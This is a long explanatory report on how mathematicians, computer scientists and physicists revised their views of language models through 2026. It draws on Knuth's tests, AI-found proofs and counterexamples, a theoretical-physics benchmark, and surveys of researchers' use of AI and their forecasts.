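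## How mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists revised their views

Mathematicians can test a language model without a laboratory, on problems they know are hard because they have tried to solve them. Several well-known researchers wrote about the models in the early years of chatbots and again in 2026, so we can compare their earlier and later opinions.

### Knuth's twenty questions

In April 2023, Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, came up with 20 questions for ChatGPT. A graduate student put them to the chatbot, and Knuth (2023) posted the answers with his comments. He thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write. He also said ChatGPT was "definitely not like a Markov model", a simple program that continues a text in the most predictable way. Knuth did not dismiss ChatGPT as a mere next-word predictor, but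 he objected that its fluent writing made false statements convincing.

For example, ChatGPT said that Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* had 51 chapters, and it named three parts and gave the number of chapters in each. Knuth thought this read like the best answer so far, but the novel has 77 chapters and none of the details were right. He also asked why the program Mathematica gives the wrong value for a binomial coefficient. ChatGPT answered that Mathematica incorrectly returns 0, but 0 is the correct value and Mathematica returns 1.

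Knuth decided to leave such research to others and to work on concepts that are "authentic and trustworthy". His test gave little evidence about mathematical ability, because most questions concerned general knowledge or style. The student had also used the ordinary ChatGPT rather than GPT-4, which Knuth noted did better. A month later, Knuth reported that GPT-4 had given the best possible answer to one of his programming questions.

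### An hour on Knuth's own problem

Knuth (2026) begins *Claude's Cycles* with "Shock! Shock!" Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks, and he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

The problem uses a grid of points (i, j, k), where each coordinate runs from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way routes leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, except that a coordinate at m − 1 returns to 0. The task is to divide the routes into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. For m = 3, this means dividing 81 routes into three trips through 27 points. Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had used a computer to find one for every m from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule.

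Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to record every attempt. Simple formulas failed. Random searches found solutions for small grids but no pattern, and after the 25th attempt Claude noted that it needed "pure math". On the 30th, it went back to a solution that a random search had found ten attempts earlier. It noticed that the choice of route in each layer of the grid depended on only one coordinate. From this it wrote a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, about an hour after the session began. If s is the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, the rule for the first trip is:

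| Layer | Step |
|---|---|
| s = 0 | Raise i if j = m − 1, otherwise raise k |
| 0 < s < m − 1 | Raise k if i = m − 1, otherwise raise j |
| s = m − 1 | Raise k if i = 0, otherwise raise j |

Stappers tested the program for every odd m up to 101, but testing can't cover all odd numbers, so Knuth wrote a proof himself. Kim Morrison then translated the proof into Lean, a proof-checking language, and Lean confirmed it. Knuth calculated that exactly 760 solutions of this kind exist. He looked at several others and found none nicer than Claude's.

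People did more than write the proof. Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and kept reminding it to document its work. When he asked it to continue with even values of m, it eventually could no longer run its own programs properly. Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, then used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a rule for even m from 8 upwards. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of that rule, and Ho did not edit it. Knuth had tested ChatGPT in 2023 with questions whose answers he did not need, but three years later a model gave him a result that he wanted for his book and could verify himself.

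### From contest problems to research

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made two predictions about the models in 2024, and the first held up much better than the second. In September, he compared working with OpenAI's o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, and thought that one or two further improvements might make it a competent one. In November, he expected the problems in FrontierMath, then a new benchmark, to stay too hard for AI for at least several years. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems even in the hardest tier, which Epoch AI had added after Tao's comment.

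Many mathematicians began to take the models seriously in July 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). That month, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while former medallists marked OpenAI's. Live Science reported that Google's model scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, within the time allowed. The year before, people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the computer then needed days to solve them. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the result did not show that a model could do research. But mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too unreliable began to try them.

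Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI in early 2026 that he still considered olympiad gold a good baseline. Further evidence in February was mixed. Eleven mathematicians had set ten research problems for a test called First Proof, and Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

The next major result came in May, on a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Erdős knew that a suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under his conjecture, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The mathematician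 Will Sawin then worked out an explicit figure, showing that more than n^1.014 pairs are possible for infinitely many values of n.

Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it. Litt called it the first result from an autonomous AI that he found interesting in itself. A week after publication, people adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

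In July, Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point to another. According to the conjecture, if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, as measured by its Jacobian determinant, then another polynomial map can reverse it. To check a counterexample, one only has to calculate the determinant and find, for instance, two points that the map sends to the same place. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, and Kevin Buzzard's colleagues at Imperial College London were discussing it over lunch, Fortune (2026) reported. Tao, who had compared a model to a mediocre student two years earlier, wrote an explanation of the counterexample that month, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that it was extremely quick to verify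 but very unlikely to turn up in a blind search.

### Navier–Stokes, 372 open problems and 3-SAT

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can make the flow's speed become infinite in a finite time. The prize rules allow such a force in a proof of breakdown. About 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer had checked it in Lean.

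*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The outcome would change how much of the idea can be credited to the agents, but not whether the proof is correct. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down even without an outside force.

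On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about one in 17 of the problems it tried. An average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That success rate is low for a mathematician working on a single problem, but a company can afford many failures at that price.

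One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial ones have a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Pagel reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean.

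Between these two announcements, on 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps, and although researchers had found faster methods, all of them took exponential time. The hypothesis held that every algorithm must, meaning that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. For every c above zero, both new algorithms take fewer than 2^(cn) steps when n is large enough.

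The proof checker Lean confirmed OpenAI's proof, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The result does not settle whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the exponential time hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

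### Researchers whose field was next

The title of AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes how researchers felt after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved. Mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's release three weeks earlier had been just as varied. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought of the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that had seemed entirely unrelated, and called those solutions deeply creative. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his part of group theory on the list of solved problems, about a year earlier than he had expected. He adds that some people were still saying the solved problems in their fields had not been very important.

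Other mathematicians accepted that the results were impressive but condemned how OpenAI had released them. Henry Wilton wrote that open problems give a research community its structure and long-term goals, and that OpenAI had taken these away without giving anyone time to prepare. He also objected that the papers named no authors and had not been submitted to journals. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said the release had "annihilated" his research field, according to International Business Times UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026), and warned that it could discourage young researchers. If anything, these complaints become more serious as the models improve.

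Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had followed the models closely for years. In September 2025 he reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his proofs, and said he would have called the idea clever if it had come from a student. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he describes the October release as one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. He quotes Omer Reingold, who joked that he had said nothing when AI came for Navier–Stokes, because he never worked on it, but realised things were serious when it came for a problem in his own area. Many specialists probably changed their minds in a similar way, because results in a distant field are hard to judge, but they knew exactly why they had struggled with the problems in their own.

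Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to find even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method gives. One of OpenAI's papers proved the conjecture. Moshkovitz had always believed it, although many of her colleagues had doubts, so the proof showed she was right but also took away her main goal.

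Some of the results contradicted what most experts believed. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a certain kind of help from a classical computer is enough to carry out any quantum operation efficiently. Most specialists thought it was not, but one of the October papers proved that it is. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the unit distance conjecture, which researchers had spent years relying on or trying to prove, also turned out to be false. The bias towards likely answers that McCoy and colleagues had found in earlier models did not prevent these results.

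### Why a proof was harder to dismiss than a chat

Two people can read the same chat transcript and disagree about whether the model understood anything, as Bender and Bubeck did in their 2025 debate. A formal proof leaves much less room for disagreement. The writer states the theorem in Lean's language and breaks the argument into steps, which a small program called the kernel checks one by one against fixed logical rules. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step passes. The theorem then follows from the axioms, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search.

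Readers don't have to read all 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they do have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a perfect proof of the wrong theorem. The statement of the result on zeros above 7/8 is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to hide a trick in it. Other problems need long chains of new definitions, where an error is easier to miss.

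Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results in the October papers came with a complete Lean proof, so somebody has to read the remaining 200 or more to check them. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

These papers can be hard to read. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games paper seemed to have been written by someone on psychedelics, and that nobody could get through it without help from AI. It cites irrelevant work and uses what she called a "completely new bizarre code". Yet Lean had confirmed the proof. This was the reverse of what Knuth found in 2023, when excellent prose contained false statements. Bender and colleagues had argued that readers supply the coherence they find in a model's text. That may explain why the answer about *The Haj* was so convincing,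 but it can't explain how a model produced a proof that Lean accepts even though an expert struggles to follow it.

People can read a correct proof without learning anything from it. Aaronson wrote in October that apparently no human yet understood almost any of the new proofs. The mathematician David Bessis had argued in April that mathematics exists to produce understanding, and that theorems are only part of this. His example, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), is his own second-best theorem, whose proof is only a few pages long and easy once the right preliminary ideas are in place. A tally of hard proofs would give him little credit for it. People who share his view can accept every result of 2026 and still think that the most valuable part of mathematics remains to be done, though they would have to explain why models could not help with the preliminary ideas.

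### Counterexamples and other proofs

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, describes the models' limits in a new way by dividing AI's results into two kinds. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. The others apply known techniques that experts had not known about or had not thought to use on those problems.

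The first half of this description fitted the news at the time. Counterexamples had disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and two more long-standing conjectures fell in the last ten days of July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Kevin Buzzard titled a post on his Xena blog *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Counterexamples may have appeared first because a model can try thousands of candidates and people can often check a successful one in an hour, while a 60-page proof takes much longer to confirm.

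The pattern did not last. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) made a broader count in December, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. The two counts probably overlap, since both cover the October release, and the gap between a fifth and a quarter is too small to mean much. But neither count supports the idea that the models are mainly good at counterexamples.

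The same analysis found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in any single year was four. How often papers mention a problem is a rough measure of its importance and a poor measure of its difficulty. Its advantage is that researchers mentioned these problems for their own reasons, before anyone knew which ones a model would solve.

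Schneier on Security's second category is harder to test by counting, because most human proofs also combine known techniques. Two of the October solutions fit the category well. Sauer recognised his own method in them, although he was stunned by where it had been used. The code in the Unique Games proof fits less well, since Moshkovitz, who knows the earlier constructions, had not seen anything like it.

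### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work, but they can compare an answer with one an expert has already worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while a specialist in a neighbouring field would take much longer. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that they extend a known result with known methods. They converted every answer into hard-to-guess numbers, and a computer did the marking.

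In one problem, the agent has to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the study of black holes, in a model universe with four dimensions. A published paper contains a similar calculation for five dimensions. The agent has to find or recall that paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this with the original calculations at hand.

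| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list price |

Access to the web made little difference, even though many problems depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. But memory alone was not enough for the Page time problem, where Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and so answered the published question instead of the one they were given.

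The researchers initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found that the error in each case was in the expert's own solution. A model and an expert could also have made the same mistake without anyone noticing, but this is unlikely because the answers are so hard to guess. The only problem that no model solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and its intended solution involves some play on the wording. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

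### Physicists who do not trust the models with their own work

Five months earlier, the physicist Jacques Distler had a very different experience. Distler (2026), in *Code*, calls Claude Opus 4.7 "unfathomably good at generating code" but says he was only moderately impressed by its physics. He was most impressed when, in answer to one question, it said it didn't know and would not waste his time guessing. His colleague Andreas Karch had been trying to get Claude to evaluate a set of Feynman diagrams, the terms of a standard calculation in particle physics. Distler described the results as "nothing short of hopeless", although ordinary software has been able to do such calculations for decades. He decided to do the whole computation himself and was still looking for physics he would trust Claude with.

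Karch later contributed a problem to TheoPhysEval. The models in that test were newer, which may explain much of the difference, but nobody has reported giving them Distler's diagrams. Distler's account of his coding work with Claude suggests another reason for the difference. Claude did well at modernising two programs that came with extensive tests. Where there was no test, it once wrote a text conversion that failed on unusual characters such as the mathematical letter 𝔸. New physics calculations often have no test either. If a model got 98% of such calculations right and its errors were independent, a project that depends on ten of them would have all ten right only 82% of the time. The physicist would not know which calculation to recheck.

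A correct final number is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models derive published results and extend them to new conditions, makes this point about tests based on numerical agreement. The models' remaining failures on the benchmark involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra.

Chandra and colleagues do not think their result means that agents can do physics on their own. They note that AI had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026, although it had solved famous problems in mathematics. A physicist has to construct a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into a calculation before there is an answer to verify. From their own work and conversations, Chandra and colleagues have the impression that agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people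 find uninteresting, and rarely switch to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard.

Supervisors used to give calculations like these to new graduate students, who learned the methods from them and sometimes got a first publication. Chandra and colleagues think this is no longer appropriate unless everyone understands that the student is doing the calculation for practice.

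## What surveys say about how widely opinion has changed

Patro, Gusev and Knuth publicly described their experiences with the newer models, but such accounts can't show how common a change of mind is. Researchers' impressions of what their colleagues think can also be badly wrong. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues measured the accuracy of these impressions in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) by asking researchers for their own opinions and for a guess at everyone else's.

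### Language researchers before ChatGPT

The survey ran in May and June 2022 among specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Michael and colleagues report the answers of 327 people, about 5% of those who qualified by co-authoring at least two papers in the field's main venues within about three years.

Of those who took a side, 51% agreed at least weakly with the statement that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Bender and Koller had argued the opposite two years earlier, so about half of these specialists already rejected their conclusion before ChatGPT existed. Respondents could agree without believing that GPT-3 understood language, because the statement was about what some model could do in principle, and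 each respondent decided what "understand" should mean. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement allowed the model images or sensor data as well as text.

The even split depends partly on who answered. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. People in the United States made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. If the US share of the sample had matched that of the membership, overall agreement would have been roughly 45%.

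Respondents guessed the split on understanding almost exactly, but they greatly overestimated support for the statement that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the data and computing power that could exist this century. They expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, and 17% did. Enthusiasts for scaling probably got more attention than their numbers would suggest. The same could be true of scientists who publicly say that AI has changed their minds or that it never will.

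### More use and more worry

The academic publisher Wiley has surveyed researchers in all fields for its "ExplanAItions" studies. The second of two rounds in the 2024 study drew 4,946 responses in August and September, according to *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025). Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025, according to its press release *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*. The table combines figures from Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* and from the news site Futurism.

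| What Wiley measured | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who use AI tools at all | 57% | 84% |
| Researchers who use them for research and publication tasks | 45% | 62% |
| Researchers who worry about hallucinations | 51% | 64% |
| Use cases in which researchers thought AI already beat people | over half | under a third |

The 45% comes from the first 1,043 people to respond in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. A rise of 17 percentage points would very rarely occur by chance alone in samples of this size, but it could result from a change in the kind of researcher who answered.

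Between the two surveys, researchers' use of AI rose while their expectations of it fell, even though the models had improved a great deal. Wiley attributes the lower expectations to first-hand experience, which is plausible. In 2024 more than half of the researchers had not used AI in their research, so many were judging it from demonstrations and news reports. Someone who then tries it on a specialised problem may find it useful and still rate it below a colleague. In the 2025 survey, 85% said AI had made them more efficient. Only 84% of respondents used AI at all, so the 85% is presumably a share of users, which would be about 71% of the whole sample.

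The last row of the table needs more caution than the others because it gives a share of use cases, not of researchers. If Wiley counted a use case whenever most respondents favoured AI for it, a fall from 52% to 48% on each of a dozen tasks would have removed all twelve from the count. Worry about hallucinations also differs somewhat from distrust of the models. A researcher who has learned that chatbots invent references has good reason to worry, and may get more out of chatbots by checking their output.

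Wiley has an interest in these results because it supplies content to AI developers and builds research applications with partners. In its press release, it highlights that 73% of researchers want publishers to provide guidelines on AI. But Elsevier, a competitor with a similar interest, also found a steep rise in use when it surveyed about 3,200 researchers for a report it announced in *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025). Some 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier, according to *Elsevier reports*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. They used it mostly to find recent research (61%) and to collect and summarise literature (51%), but preferred their own expertise for creative work such as formulating a research question.

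Wiley's 84% and Elsevier's 58% both describe researchers in 2025, and the gap is as large as the growth either publisher found in a year. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of use, since Wiley's figure for research and publication tasks alone, 62%, is close to Elsevier's. Company records avoid this problem. Economists analysed 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Such records show which tasks scientists use a model for, but they leave out everyone who never uses it and don't show what users thought of the results.

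Both publishers' surveys also came before the coding agents that impressed Patro and Feldman the following winter, so the surveys can't show whether those agents changed opinion among scientists generally.

### Feelings about AI

Elsevier surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries about AI between December 2023 and February 2024, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*. Of the more than 2,200 researchers, 41% felt positive about the development of AI tools, 48% had mixed feelings, 10% were unsure and 1% felt negative, according to Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024).

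The journal *Nature* first published a large survey on the subject in September 2023, with 1,600 researchers from many disciplines, according to Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers*. In June 2026 it published a poll of 1,907 scientists, who were much more negative. Almost 48% felt negative towards AI and 30% felt positive, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*.

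The negative shares, 1% and then 48% two and a half years later, can't be compared directly. Nearly half of Elsevier's respondents chose "mixed feelings", and many of them might have called themselves negative if forced to pick a side. The positive shares, 41% and 30%, are somewhat easier to compare, but the two organisations asked different people different questions. The figures give little evidence of a surge in enthusiasm, but they can't establish how much approval fell.

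Other answers in the 2026 poll show why scientists' feelings about the models are a poor guide to what they think the models can do. About 63% said that the risks of using tools such as LLMs to help analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits, yet almost 60% believed they would fall behind if they did not use AI in their work. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views. Many of these critics probably think AI works well enough to give their competitors an advantage, since avoiding a useless tool would be unlikely to put them behind.

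Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies higher education, lists the objections it hears most often from biomedical sceptics. One is that the output is not good enough for specialised research. Others concern AI's social and environmental effects and the integrity of the scientific record, which a better model would not necessarily resolve. In one of Anthropic's interviews with scientists, a medical scientist did not trust AI systems with a company's data, partly because of confidentiality. Patro also still had serious objections after the agents changed his mind, so a survey could count him as a frequent user, a convert or a critic, depending on the question.

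### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 experienced AI researchers had worked on the report since the summer of 2024, and 475 people were surveyed alongside it. TechSpot reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a system that matches or surpasses people across the full range of mental work.

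The question set a very high bar, so this figure doesn't prove that most experts think LLMs are overrated, though people sometimes cite it that way. A model could write most of a laboratory's software and prove theorems, yet fall short of general intelligence because it cannot keep learning after training. The panel listed continual learning among the weaknesses of current systems, along with long-term planning and memory for specific events. The question was also about scaling, so a respondent who expected AGI to come from some new method should have answered "unlikely" too. Training with rewards for correct answers, which produced the reasoning models, was arguably such a method, and it was only just coming into wide use when the panel did its work.

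Many specialists respect the models but doubt that scaling is enough. In the 2022 survey, 57% of the language researchers agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, but only 17% thought that scaling existing techniques could solve practically every important problem in their field. At least about 40% must therefore have agreed with the first statement but not the second.

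AI researchers also disagree about whether the technology will be good for people. University College London surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models, and Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes the result in its title. That is a third subject, separate from both usefulness and AGI, and newspaper reports about "sceptical experts" often run the three together. (Surveys that ask for the date of a future milestone raise further problems, which the next section takes up.)

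### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Even people who agree about the present can have very different expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 American adults, whom a polling company surveyed online in August 2026. Park's detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), explains the method. Respondents were asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

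The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The public's percentages exclude people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% depending on the question. Among all adults asked, the share expecting such a discovery was closer to a third. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

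Anthropic's staff have an interest in the answer because their employer sells the technology, and its value depends on what people expect the models to do. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job there. But staff also use the newest models every day and see improvements early. Sacher and colleagues, who published the study through Anthropic, favour this explanation and point out that the groups reason about unemployment in much the same way. Their data can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of self-interest and choice of employer. The groups' agreement about the present is also limited. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

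A gap between insiders and the public also exists beyond Anthropic. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which does not sell AI, said in an interview with Wiblin that experts are optimistic and the public is increasingly apprehensive.

The pollsters asked 7,613 American adults the same questions in the second half of September 2026. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, a larger change than for any other answer. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof between the two polls, which may have contributed, but two polls five weeks apart aren't enough to establish the cause. Neither group was a sample of scientists, who might know better than the public what a Nobel-level discovery requires.

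### Whether individual scientists changed their minds

Most of these surveys drew a new sample each time, so they show only the net change in opinion, which can be small even when many people change their minds. SciPinion, a company that polls a community of scientists every year, found that 68.3% were somewhat or very optimistic about AI in their field in 2023 and 69.8% in 2024 (SciPinion's *Scientists’ Evolving Views on AI*). That 1.5-point rise could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that 20% of the community became optimistic while 18.5% stopped being so.

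The share of respondents who were "very optimistic" fell from 26.9% to 22.2%, while the share who were "somewhat optimistic" rose from 41.4% to 47.6%. The share with strong concerns rose from 5.4% to 8.7%. The largest change was towards the moderate answer, although SciPinion suggests that opinion is polarising.

SciPinion has also asked scientists directly whether their optimism has changed. In the 2025 round, which had 210 answers, several of those who explained their answers were former sceptics. One had started using AI for protein modelling and microbial DNA analysis, and said that seeing it work "removes the initial skepticism". Another had become less optimistic, having hoped that AI could write regulatory documents "until I learned about the hallucinations". As the first example shows, nearly all these surveys have the weakness that "AI" can mean a chatbot, a protein model or both.

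For *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026), SciPinion asked respondents whether they had become more or less optimistic over the past year. It also asked, for the first time, whether their views came mainly from hands-on experience or from what others were saying. Of the 65 people who answered the question about optimism, 14 left a comment. Seven of those 14 had become less optimistic and four had become more optimistic. All four who had become more optimistic mentioned better tools or expected them to improve further, and one wrote that invented references had become less common but that "you still have to check". Most of the seven who had become less optimistic wrote about bias, misuse, students who no longer think for themselves or the state of the world, and only two clearly complained about what AI can do (SciPinion).

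Fourteen volunteers are far too few to represent scientists, but two of them had also commented in 2025, which gives a rare chance to follow the same people. Both had grown more negative each time. One complained in 2025 that there were "no obvious improvements", and a year later that misunderstanding and misuse were rampant.

Scientists in general have clearly taken up AI. Two publishers with separate samples found large increases in use between 2024 and 2025, and neither result relied on scientists recalling their earlier opinions. There is no comparable evidence that approval of AI rose, and there is some evidence that it fell. It is less clear whether most scientists now think the models can do more than they once believed, because the surveys asked mainly about use, worries and feelings. Researchers could test this better by asking the same scientists every year which tasks in their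 own field a named model can do, and then having them try those tasks with the model.

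## How expert forecasts of AI have moved since 2016

The longest series of dated forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do everything that people do. The questions hardly changed between the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so readers can compare the answers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines, without human help, can do any task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each. *Thousands of AI Authors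 on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the source for the later two rounds and the comparison with 2016.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the second interval. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the others. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it offered people $50 each to take part, and 15% of those it reached responded.

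Some forecasts moved later over this period. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every occupation moved 28 years later, while the date for every task barely changed. Respondents also dated narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 such tasks moved earlier, and the average change across all 32 was one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that were already in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since 2016. This is probably partly because Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, even if AI might already have achieved it, and respondents in 2023 could hardly give a year that had passed.

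### Why two similar questions lie 69 years apart

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly, and the forecast dates for the two should almost coincide. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in each of the three surveys. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about tasks while 774 answered the one about occupations. A difference between the two groups is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, and the questions themselves probably do.

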